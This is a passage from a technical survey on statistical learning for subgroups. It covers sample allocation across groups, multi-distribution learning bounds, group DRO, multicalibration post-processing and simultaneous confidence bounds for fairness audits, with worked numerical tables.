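The factor $1/P(g)$ appears in the earlier sample sizes because a learner sampling at random from the whole population needs $1/P(g)$ draws, on average, to find one member of $g$. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 200,000 contains 2,000 of its members on average, and the learner needs about 207,500 draws for a 95% chance of getting at least 2,000. If the learner can sample directly from the group's own distribution, for instance through a patient register, 2,000 draws are enough.

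When the total number of records is fixed, every extra record from the small group means one fewer from everyone else. The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 records. The error columns give $\sqrt{d_H/n_g}$, the scale of the excess risk when ERM trains on that part of the data alone, with $d_H = 10$.

| Records from the 1% group | Records from the rest | Error scale, 1% group | Error scale, rest | Effective sample size |
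|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.316 | 0.032 | 10,000 |
| 450 | 9,550 | 0.149 | 0.032 | 9,723 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 8,159 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 5,101 |

Raising the group's count from 100 to 2,000 cuts its error scale by a factor of 4.5 and increases that of the rest by 11%. The last column uses a formula from Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*. For disjoint groups that cover the population, the effective sample size is

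$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum_{g}\frac{P(g)^2}{n_g}\right)^{-1}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of random draws from the population that would estimate an overall average as well as the sample drawn group by group, if outcomes vary equally within each group. If a hospital with 10,000 records adds 1,900 members of a small group, the other groups keep all their records, but $n_{\text{eff}}$ rises only to 10,096.

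These figures assume that the learner weights each group by its share of the population. Without these weights, ERM minimises an average that doesn't match the population and can produce a rule that is wrong for most people, as it did when the clinic with the reversed severity scale was given too much weight.

### Dividing a fixed sample

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, asked which division gives the lowest overall risk. They model the risk on each of several disjoint groups as

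$$L(\hat h \mid g) \approx A_g\,n_g^{-p} + B_g\,n^{-q} + C_g.$$

The first term is the error that only more examples from the group itself can reduce, the second is the error that more examples from any group can reduce, and $C_g$ is the error that remains with unlimited data. Moving examples between groups stops reducing the overall error when $P(g)A_g n_g^{-(p+1)}$ is the same for every group, so the best counts are proportional to $(P(g)A_g)^{1/(p+1)}$.

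With equal $A_g$ and $p = 1/2$, a 1% group should supply 4.5% of the sample (the second row of the table). With $p = 1$, it should supply 9.1%. Under this model, even an analyst who cares only about overall risk should oversample small groups. The effective sample size, by contrast, is highest when the sample matches the population. The two differ because the effective sample size describes the estimation of one average, to which every example contributes, whereas in the model of Rolf and colleagues each group has something of its own to learn, and its first few hundred examples reduce its risk the most.

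Rolf and colleagues tested how each group's share of the training data affects loss. They used five datasets with two groups each: images of animals and vehicles, skin lesions from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, online-course records split by education, and census incomes split by sex. For each dataset they fixed the size of the training set, at between 3,897 and 50,000 examples, and varied one group's share from 0 to 1. In the image task, where animals made up 10% of the population, overall loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. For skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20%. Between these extremes the overall loss was nearly flat, while the loss on each group could change considerably. A designer can therefore often add data from a group on which the model does poorly,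 and take less from the other, with little increase in overall loss.

The fitted exponent $p$ differed widely between the datasets. For the images, it was 0.47 and 0.54 for the two groups, close to the theoretical 1/2, and data from the other group had almost no effect. For the book reviews, it was 0.07 and 0.02, and the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from each genre.

To test whether a small pilot sample can reveal the right division, Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the model, and used it to choose the division that would minimise the larger of the two losses. Over ten trials, this gave a lower average worst-group loss than equal or proportional sampling, without raising the overall loss. But the recommended share for a new sample of 40,000 reviews was unstable, ranging from almost zero to 82% depending on the pilot sample.

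*When does Subgroup Balance Matter* (2025) also found that a group's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others. It proposes predicting which case applies by measuring how separable the groups are in the model's latent representation, the internal features it computes from each input. An organisation could use such a test to avoid collecting data that would not help, though someone could also misuse it to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

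### Groups that a sampler cannot reach directly

All of this requires a list of groups and a way to find their members. Often researchers learn which group a record belongs to only after paying for it. Harding and colleagues give the example of a survey of body mass index with a budget of \$1,000. A quarter of the state's adults are physically active, but the surveyors learn who they are only from a questionnaire given after the measurement. An urban clinic charges \$1 per person, and 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges \$2 per person, and a quarter of its patients are active, the same share as in the state.

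| Plan | Active | Inactive | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 urban patients | 800 | 200 | 346 |
| 500 rural patients | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| 152 urban and 424 rural patients | 228 | 348 | 529 |

The last plan maximises the effective sample size, and Harding and colleagues prove that no other plan and estimator can do better in the worst case, apart from terms that vanish faster as the budget grows. Here it is only 6% better than the plan that copies the population. For prediction, their upper and lower bounds are further apart. With two groups, they differ by a factor of 14 when the smaller group has 1% of the population. The method also assumes that outcomes within a group follow the same distribution at every source. A clinic with a reversed scale would violate this assumption.

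Overlapping groups cause a different problem because a learner cannot set their shares of the sample independently. Suppose the hospital separately draws 1,000 older patients and 1,000 clinic patients. About 67 patients in the first draw also attend the clinic, and about 200 in the second are older. If an analyst pools the two draws, 22% of the older patients in the pool come from the clinic, compared with 6.7% in the population. The model's measured error on older patients would be about 10.8%, although its true error is 7%. The analyst can avoid this by sampling separately from each cell of patients with the same group memberships and weighting the cells, but many overlapping groups can create too many cells for this to be practical.

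### Minimising the largest group risk

So far the analyst has chosen the counts before training. A learner can also decide during training where to draw next, and for one objective this saves a great deal of data. Let $g_1, \dots, g_k$ be the groups. The worst-group objective asks for a predictor $f$ with

$$\max_{i \le k} L(f \mid g_i) \le V^* + \varepsilon, \qquad V^* = \min_{h \in H}\,\max_{i \le k} L(h \mid g_i).$$

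Multi-distribution learning extends this problem to any $k$ distributions. They need not be parts of one population, and the same record may have different label probabilities in two of them. The learner can request an example from any distribution at any time, and its sample size is the total number of requests.

The simplest method draws about $d_H/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each of the $k$ groups, or about $kd_H/\varepsilon^2$ in total, and picks the member of $H$ with the lowest worst-group empirical risk. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) states that uniform convergence on every group needs that many examples. On-demand sampling needs only about $(d_H + k)/\varepsilon^2$. With $d_H = k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirement falls from a million examples to 20,000.

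### A game between a learner and a reweighter

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, proved this for finite classes, with $\ln|H|$ in place of $d_H$. Their algorithm is a game. A learner keeps a probability for every predictor in $H$, and an opponent, the reweighter, keeps a probability for every group. A round has three steps:

1. Pick a group at random with the reweighter's probabilities and draw one example from it.
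2. Compute the loss of every predictor on that example, and shift the learner's probabilities towards predictors with low loss.
3. Compute the learner's average loss on one example from each group, and shift the reweighter's probabilities towards groups with high loss.

The final predictor is random and uses the learner's probabilities averaged over all rounds. Call this mixture $\bar p$, and let $\bar q$ be the reweighter's average mixture of groups. After enough rounds, neither side could have done better by more than $\varepsilon$ per round with any single fixed choice. If $v$ is the average loss during the game, then

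$$\max_{i} L(\bar p \mid g_i) \le v + \varepsilon \le \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid \bar q) + 2\varepsilon \le V^* + 2\varepsilon.$$

The last step holds because a predictor's risk on a mixture of groups cannot exceed its largest group risk.

Fewer examples are needed because of how the two sides use data. One example is enough to update the whole class $H$, because every predictor can be scored on it. The reweighter needs $k$ examples, one per group, but these do not depend on either side's current probabilities, so the same $k$ examples can be reused for $k$ rounds. A round therefore uses two examples on average. About $(\ln|H| + k\ln(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough, so the two sides' contributions to the total number of examples add instead of multiplying. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also prove a matching lower bound.

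When there are only a few groups, the constants outweigh this advantage. With three groups, 1,000 predictors, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's number of rounds corresponds to about 3.5 million examples, while the simple method needs about 7,000 by the union bound.

As before, a majority vote removes the randomness but can double the error. The guarantee becomes $2V^* + \varepsilon$, which is useless once $V^*$ reaches about 1/4.

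### Infinite classes

A learner cannot keep a probability for each of infinitely many predictors, so an algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) runs ERM on the current mixture of groups. It draws about $d_H/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples for ERM in each of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so the total contains a term of order $d_H/\varepsilon^4$. Whether a total of order $(d_H + k)/\varepsilon^2$ was possible remained open until two independent solutions appeared in December 2023.

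Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reuse the data. Their algorithm keeps about $w_i(d_H + k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples from group $i$, where $w_i$ is the largest weight the group has had so far, and draws more only after some group's weight has at least doubled. The total is then $(d_H + k)/\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of these largest weights. That sum would be close to $k$ if each group in turn held nearly all the weight in the mixture.

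The game is too short for many groups to reach a large weight in turn. A group's weight takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more in any round. The game lasts only about $\ln(k/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so the number of groups that ever reach 1/4 is at most logarithmic. A more careful version of the argument covers smaller weights and gives a logarithmic bound on the sum of the groups' largest weights.

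Peng reduces the number of rounds instead. The game needs fewer rounds when the losses on different groups are close together, so his algorithm first runs a coarser version of itself to narrow their spread. Doing this once lowers the total number of examples from order $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^3$, and repeating it brings the total close to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang and colleagues point out that Peng's method takes exponential time even with an ERM oracle, while their own method needs only the oracle.

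The predictor is again random. Zhang and colleagues show that a learner that must return a single member of $H$ needs at least order $kd_H/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the worst case, so it loses the whole advantage of on-demand sampling.

### How often the learner must go back for data

A hospital network cannot update its model after each patient before deciding where to recruit the next. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) therefore study how the number of examples needed depends on the number of rounds of data collection. In the realizable setting, where one member of $H$ makes no errors on any group, they show that $r$ rounds require about $d_H k^{c/r}/\varepsilon$ examples, where $c$ lies between 1 and 2. A single round requires $kd_H/\varepsilon$ examples, and about $\ln k$ rounds are enough to achieve the optimal $(d_H + k)/\varepsilon$.

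The lower bound uses groups of unequal difficulty. Suppose that, of 100 groups, one takes $d$ examples to learn, ten take $d/10$ each, and 89 take $d/100$ each. The learner doesn't know which groups are harder, and data from one group are no help in learning another. With three rounds, the learner can draw $d/100$ from every group, then $d/10$ from each of the 11 that remain unsolved, then $d$ from the last, for a total of $3.1d$. With two rounds, it has to skip a stage. It can draw $d/100$ from every group and then $d$ from each of the 11 unsolved, for a total of $12d$, or $d/10$ from every group and then $d$ from the last, for a total of $11d$, so it needs at least $11d$. With one round, it needs $100d$.

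In the agnostic setting, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reach the optimal sample size in about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. It is still open whether far fewer rounds would suffice. They prove that the number of rounds for methods of this kind must grow at least roughly as some power of $k$, so an improvement would need a new technique.

### Label noise and the cost of checking

Learning takes $(d_H + k)/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable setting and $(d_H + k)/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic setting. Bounded label noise is an intermediate setting in which the earlier margin condition holds and all groups share one ideal classifier in $H$, whose chance of error on any record is at most some $\eta$ below 1/2. For one group and constant $\eta$, ERM needs only about $d_H/\varepsilon$ examples. One might therefore hope that $(d_H + k)/\varepsilon$ examples suffice for $k$ groups.

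Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this is impossible. With noise of 25% in every group, any method needs at least order

$$\frac{d_H}{\varepsilon} + k\,\min\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{d_H}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples, even if it may return a different predictor for each group. The reason is that a learner can stop drawing from a group only once it knows that its current predictor works there. With 25% noise, telling an error rate of 25% from $25\% + \varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ if the best predictor never errs. The alternative is to learn the group from its own data, at a cost of $d_H/\varepsilon$. For $d_H = 10$, $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hoped-for total was 11,000 and the lower bound is 101,000, about the same as learning every group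 separately.

This is consistent with the fast rate that Sun and colleagues obtained under their Bernstein condition, because their predictor needs about $\ln(|G||H|)/\varepsilon$ examples from every group, as many as learning each group separately would require.

### What the worst-group benchmark allows

The benchmark $V^*$ is the risk of one common predictor on its worst group, so the objective is weaker than the multi-group one. With the reversed severity scale, $V^* = 1$, so every predictor meets the objective. The game would produce a better predictor, the coin toss between the two rules, but that still fails the multi-group objective.

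The additive sample size also depends on having a common predictor. Hanashiro and colleagues cite an earlier result that when $m$ predictors together serve all the groups with little error, the sample size is about $(md_H + k)/\varepsilon$. If every group needs its own predictor, then $m = k$ and the sample size is again about $kd_H/\varepsilon$.

A noisy group can dominate the objective. Suppose one clinic's true outcomes are predictable from the record, but a random 30% of its labels are wrong. Every predictor has a measured risk of at least 0.3 there, so $V^*$ is at least 0.3 and the objective permits 30% error in every other group. If the risks elsewhere are lower, the reweighter also puts most of its weight on the noisy clinic, where further training achieves little. Comparing each group's risk with the lowest achievable in that group would avoid this, but those lowest risks are unknown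 in advance. Hanashiro and colleagues show that competing with them under bounded noise adds a term of order $k\sqrt{d_H}/\varepsilon$ to the lower bound. This term exceeds the number of examples needed for checking only when $d_H$ is greater than $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### A bound that can guide training

The results above concern sample sizes for algorithms that choose which group to sample from. Atbir and colleagues presented a bound at AISTATS in 2026 for worst-group objectives that an analyst can compute for a particular trained model. The bound is PAC-Bayesian, meaning that the analyst fixes a prior probability distribution over predictors, training turns it into a posterior, and the distance between the two replaces $d_H$.

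Let the $k$ groups be disjoint and cover the population, with reference weights $\pi_i$ that add up to 1, and write $n_i$ for the sample count of $g_i$. Let $R_\alpha(h)$ be the largest weighted average of the group risks when no group's weight may exceed $\pi_i/\alpha$. This is conditional value at risk applied to groups, and it equals the worst-group risk if $\alpha$ is at most the smallest $\pi_i$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the sample and the draw of $h$ from the posterior,

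$$R_\alpha(h) \le \hat R_\alpha(h) + \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^k \pi_i\,\frac{K(h) + \ln(2k\sqrt{n_i}/\delta)}{2\alpha n_i}},$$

where $\hat R_\alpha$ uses the empirical group risks and $K(h)$ is the logarithm of how much more probable $h$ is under the posterior than under the prior. The full paper, *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), also covers measures that keep the weights closer to $\pi$, with the same margin.

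Separate sampling tightens this bound. The hospital's age and clinic groups form four disjoint cells with 200, 800, 2,800 and 6,200 expected records. If $\pi$ matches the population, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.29 even when $K(h) = 0$. The proof bounds each group's risk from its own examples, so the same argument works if the hospital draws 2,500 records from each cell. With equal weights and $\alpha = 1/4$, the measure is again the worst-cell risk, and the margin falls to 0.085.

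Because the bound is computable, Atbir and colleagues train neural networks to minimise it directly, after using half of the training data to learn the prior. This produces both a model and its guarantee. They cannot choose $\alpha$ in the same way, because the bound is tightest at $\alpha = 1$, where the measure is the $\pi$-weighted average and gives the worst group no extra protection.

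## What has been measured on data

The multi-group guarantee compares a predictor's risk on each group with the risk of the best rule in $H$ for that group. Nobody can observe the best rule's true risk, so Deng and Hsu substituted a predictor from $H$ trained by ERM on the group's examples alone.

### Nested groups in census data

Deng and Hsu used twelve datasets from the US census. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over \$50,000, has a job, or has public health insurance, in California, New York, Florida and a pool of 18 states. One family of groups divides people by race, then sex, then age, which gives 54 nested groups. They tried several classes as $H$, from logistic regression and shallow decision trees to large ensembles of trees. They tested on a held-out 20% of the data and repeated each experiment ten times.

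On each group, the tree algorithm MGL-Tree did about as well as, or better than, both pooled ERM and the group's own predictor. The gains were clearest for predicting employment in California, where a tree of logistic regressions beat a pooled random forest on almost every group. Gains were largest for simple model classes and smallest for ensembles.

On some of the other datasets, pooled ERM was almost as good. Deng and Hsu suggest that its error there was close to the lowest the recorded features allow, since ensembles did no better than simple classes.

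Training on small groups sometimes gave higher test error than training on larger ones. For predicting income in California, PREPEND mostly used predictors trained on the smallest groups, while MGL-Tree often kept a predictor trained on a whole racial group or on everyone. MGL-Tree had lower test error on many groups, which Deng and Hsu attribute to overfitting by PREPEND's small-group predictors. For predicting employment on the same 54 groups, both algorithms relied on predictors trained on the smallest groups and did about equally well.

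These comparisons rank the methods but don't measure how fast error falls as $n_g$ grows. The exponents that Rolf and colleagues fitted are more direct evidence of that rate. They were close to the theoretical 1/2 for images but far below it for book reviews.

### Neural networks that fit every group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied networks large enough to fit all their training data. The first of their three datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and its smallest group is waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the smallest group is sentences that follow but contain a negation. These groups depend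 on the label as well as the input, unlike the groups used so far.

The table compares ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest group loss on the training data.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Examples in the smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| ERM, average test accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
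| ERM, worst-group training accuracy | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ERM, worst-group test accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, worst-group test accuracy | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM stopped early, worst-group test accuracy | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO stopped early, worst-group test accuracy | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss on any group, so it minimises both the average training loss and the highest group's training loss.

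Uniform convergence fails for such networks at these sample sizes. The worst group in CelebA had at least 1,387 training examples, yet its training and test error rates differed by almost 59 percentage points. Group size alone does not explain the results. The smallest group in CelebA has 25 times as many examples as the smallest group in Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy was lower on CelebA.

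Stopping training early, or penalising large weights heavily, keeps the network from fitting every training example. This narrows the gap between training and test accuracy in each group, and the choice of objective then affects accuracy on the worst group. With a heavy penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while group DRO reached 97.5% and 84.6%. In the terms used earlier, the problem was poor estimation for the unregularised networks and selection of the wrong predictor for the regularised ERM model. On MultiNLI, the heavy penalty did not help, and only early stopping worked.

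Even the regularised group DRO model on Waterbirds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. The largest group has between about 1,600 and 4,600 examples, so a gap proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ would be five to nine times as large in the smallest group. The measured gap was 15 times as large, more than the theory predicts, though this is only one model on one dataset.

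Sagawa and colleagues then added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, so that training gives more weight to small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three percentage points.

### Worst-group training on newer models

Group DRO is now a baseline for newer methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually outperformed a method that relies on a small subset of the data, but gained less than two newer methods did. On one version of an artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority examples from almost zero to about 50%, but somewhat lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

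Group DRO can also help large language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a task with nine groups. Standard group DRO lowered the loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A version that limits how much extra weight a group can receive lowered it by a further 34.4% on average, and its loss was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning on all nine groups. These figures are for loss, so they do not show how many more answers were correct.

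*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reweighted groups of problems while training a model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% with ordinary training to 37.7% with a simple form of group DRO, and to 39.6% with a form less sensitive to noisy estimates. The second form spread its weight over about 24 groups instead of 12. The gain over ordinary training is sizeable, but the two forms differ by only 1.9 points. If they were tested on separate problems from the worst group, each form would need more than 5,000 problems for that difference to reach two standard errors.

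Subgroup differences also appear when nobody retrains the model. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) put the same questions to five language models in 24 ways, varying the language, the framing and the signs of how much the user knew about the subject. The worst group scored clearly below average. Signs of the user's financial or health literacy had the strongest and most consistent effects. The underlying questions were the same for every group, so their difficulty cannot explain the differences.

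### When multicalibration post-processing helps

A model is multicalibrated if its predicted probabilities match outcomes in every group. Developers usually try to achieve this by correcting a trained model on held-out data. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works better than using all the data for ordinary training. They ran the correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets and about 1,700 times on image and text data. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each containing more than 0.5% of the data.

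On tabular data, the algorithms gave no significant improvement for simple neural networks. The table shows the largest group calibration error on a dataset of about 11,000 medical records. Isotonic regression is an older method that adjusts all predictions with one increasing function, regardless of group.

| Base model | Uncorrected | Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Isotonic regression |
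|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The two badly calibrated models in the bottom rows benefited most. But the algorithm's result is the same in every row, probably because its best setting used all the data for correction and left none for the base model. Its accuracy was 83.5%. About 17% of these records have a positive label, so always predicting the negative label would be right about 83% of the time. So the corrected predictor, though fairly well calibrated, had learned little about individual patients.

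Sampling noise can also make even a perfect predictor appear miscalibrated on small groups in such a table. A group with 0.5% of these records has about 55 members. If the outcome rate is 17%, the observed rate in a group that small has a standard deviation of five percentage points.

Post-processing helped more on images and text, where it reduced the largest group error in five of six experiments. For a vision model that detects tumours in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it further, to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the simpler methods first.

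Holding out training data for correction can reduce accuracy. On mortgage records, the neural network's group calibration was best when 40% of the training data was held out, but its accuracy was about two points lower than at 10%, where accuracy was best. Reusing the training data for correction avoids this trade-off, but on credit records it often raised the largest group error by 0.05 to 0.1.

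In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain why these algorithms need so much data. Standard versions sort predictions into bins in every round and correct each bin separately, so each bin needs enough examples. An alternative feeds the previous round's prediction into the next model as an extra feature and uses bins only at the end. They prove that this can achieve multicalibration if the models are flexible enough, but more flexible models also need more examples.

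In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) had already built an algorithm of this kind at Meta and tested it on 11 datasets, with logistic regression as the base model. The algorithm receives the features that define the groups but no list of groups, and it stops when there is no further improvement on a validation set. The table gives the average reduction in multicalibration error.

| Method | On the listed groups | On many combinations of features |
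|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

These results are compatible with those of Hansen and colleagues. MCGrad's improvement on combinations of features was 3% on the medical records and 4% on 30,000 credit records, but 93% on 3.2 million census records. The two studies also measure error differently. Tax and colleagues divide each group's calibration error by its sampling standard deviation, so the score measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration. With 300,000 test examples and predictions near 50%, an error of one percentage point scores 11, so a large reduction in the score can correspond to a small change in the probabilities.

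Mass-weighted measures have the opposite problem, because a small group can be badly calibrated and still have a small score. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports an error divided by the group's share of the data.

In live tests at Meta, MCGrad beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. These tests measured overall performance, so they show that MCGrad is safe to deploy but not that it helped particular groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) reports results by group for language models that grade other models' answers. MCGrad had the lowest calibration error in 11 of 14 comparisons with other methods, but some groups may have had as few as 30 examples for calibration.

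### Confidence bounds for a finished model

An auditor who tests a finished model on held-out records is checking only one predictor, so the bound from Hoeffding's inequality has no term for the complexity of $H$. On the same records, the margin of error is the same for a network with a billion parameters as for a classifier with a single threshold.

The number of groups still matters. If an auditor computes separate 95% intervals for 1,000 groups, about 50 of them will miss the true value. The simplest correction is the union bound, which here divides the failure probability allowed for each interval by 1,000.

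The table applies this to a model that is wrong on 10% of a group's held-out examples. The Hoeffding margin extends on either side of the observed error rate. The exact interval uses the binomial distribution and is narrower when errors are rare.

| Group's held-out examples | Hoeffding margin, one group | Hoeffding margin, 1,000 groups | Exact interval, one group | Exact interval, 1,000 groups |
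|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.326 | 3.3% to 21.8% | 0.7% to 36.3% |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.103 | 7.5% to 13.0% | 5.4% to 16.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 9.2% to 10.9% | 8.4% to 11.8% |

Correcting for 1,000 groups widens the Hoeffding margin by a factor of 1.7, while having a tenth as many examples widens it by a factor of 3.2. An auditor with 50 examples per group can say little about the error rate of even one group, but an auditor with 5,000 per group can estimate it to within about two points in all 1,000 groups.

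The term for $H$ applies again if the auditor also uses the held-out records to choose a model. Choosing among 20 versions means checking 20,000 model-group pairs, which raises the margin for 500 examples from 0.103 to 0.117.

### Simultaneous bounds for overlapping groups

The correction above allows for the worst case and does not account for overlap. If a sample happens to contain too many errors on older women, the estimates for women and for older people will probably be too high as well. The largest estimation error among overlapping groups therefore tends to be smaller than among the same number of disjoint groups.

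Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, take advantage of this with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the existing one:

1. Draw $n$ records with replacement from the $n$ held-out records.
2. For every group, compute how far the new error estimate is from the original, relative to a scale chosen for groups of that size. Record the largest result.
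3. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.
4. Multiply that value by each group's scale to get its margin.

Without the scale, tiny groups would determine the maximum because their estimates are so erratic. In the first version, the margin grows as $1/P(g)^2$, so a group with 1% of the population gets a margin 10,000 times that of the whole population, although its sampling error is only about ten times as large. A rescaled version restores the $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ rate for groups above a chosen size, which was 1% of the data in the experiments, but smaller groups still get very wide margins.

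The theorem requires a bounded loss and a family $G$ of finite VC dimension. As the sample grows, the probability that all the bounds hold approaches the chosen level, whereas the simple correction is usually too cautious. The guarantee is only approximate for small samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the rescaled bounds held in 81% to 85% of trials with 100 to 400 records, and in 88% with 1,600. Of the intervals whose true error was below a threshold of 0.5, the method could certify only 15% as below it with 100 records, but 74% with 1,600.

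Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They used data on 6,781 people and defined groups by race, sex and age. To find groups with false positive rates more than five percentage points above average, they used a weaker guarantee that, on average, at most about 10% of the flagged groups should be false alarms. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, including young African-American defendants.

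The weaker guarantee suits a search for problems, because an auditor can investigate each reported group further. Certifying that no group has a problem requires bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Another way to handle small groups is to assume that groups resemble one another. A Bayesian hierarchical model treats the groups' error rates as draws from a common distribution, estimated from all the groups. It then pulls each group's estimate towards the average, most strongly for groups with few examples.

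Suppose error rates across groups follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Using this distribution as a prior has the same effect on a group's estimated error rate as adding 35 examples, 3.5 of them errors. If a group has 15 errors in 50 examples, its estimate falls from 30% to $18.5/85$, or 22%. With 1,500 errors in 5,000 examples, the estimate falls only to 29.9%.

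This reduces the average error of the estimates if the assumption is right, but it can hide the groups an auditor most wants to find. If the small group's true error rate is 30% because its clinic records a measurement differently, data from the other groups contain no information about that problem, yet the model still moves the small group's estimate towards theirs. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian models may be more accurate than separate estimates, but objects that they do not support the same statistical and ethical analysis as confidence intervals.

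Cherian and Candès pool data across groups only to set the scale of the margins, and they leave each group's estimated error unchanged. They use the variance of the whole sample because estimating a separate variance for each group could make the bounds less reliable in small samples.

### Working with loose constants

The constants in the learning theorems are too large to use as settings for an algorithm. For infinite classes, the theorem for MGL-Tree gives a group its own predictor only if the improvement reaches a tolerance of

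$$18\sqrt{\frac{2d_H\ln(16|G|n/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

With 54 groups, $\delta = 0.05$ and $d_H = 1$, a group would need about 6.6 million examples for a five-point improvement to pass. That is twice the size of the largest census dataset in the MCGrad tests. The trees in Deng and Hsu's experiments did give small groups their own predictors, so the tolerances in those experiments were evidently much smaller.

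A practical approach is to keep the dependence on $n_g$ and choose the constant with validation data. Sagawa and colleagues did this with their $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ term. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, while $C = 4$ favoured small groups so much that larger ones did worse.

An algorithm tuned this way no longer has the theorem's guarantee, so its performance has to be verified on a separate held-out set. The constants in the held-out bound are small enough to use for planning. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of five percentage points on each of 1,000 groups requires about 2,120 held-out examples per group. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, that means drawing about 424,000 records at random from the population, or about 2,120 directly from the group.
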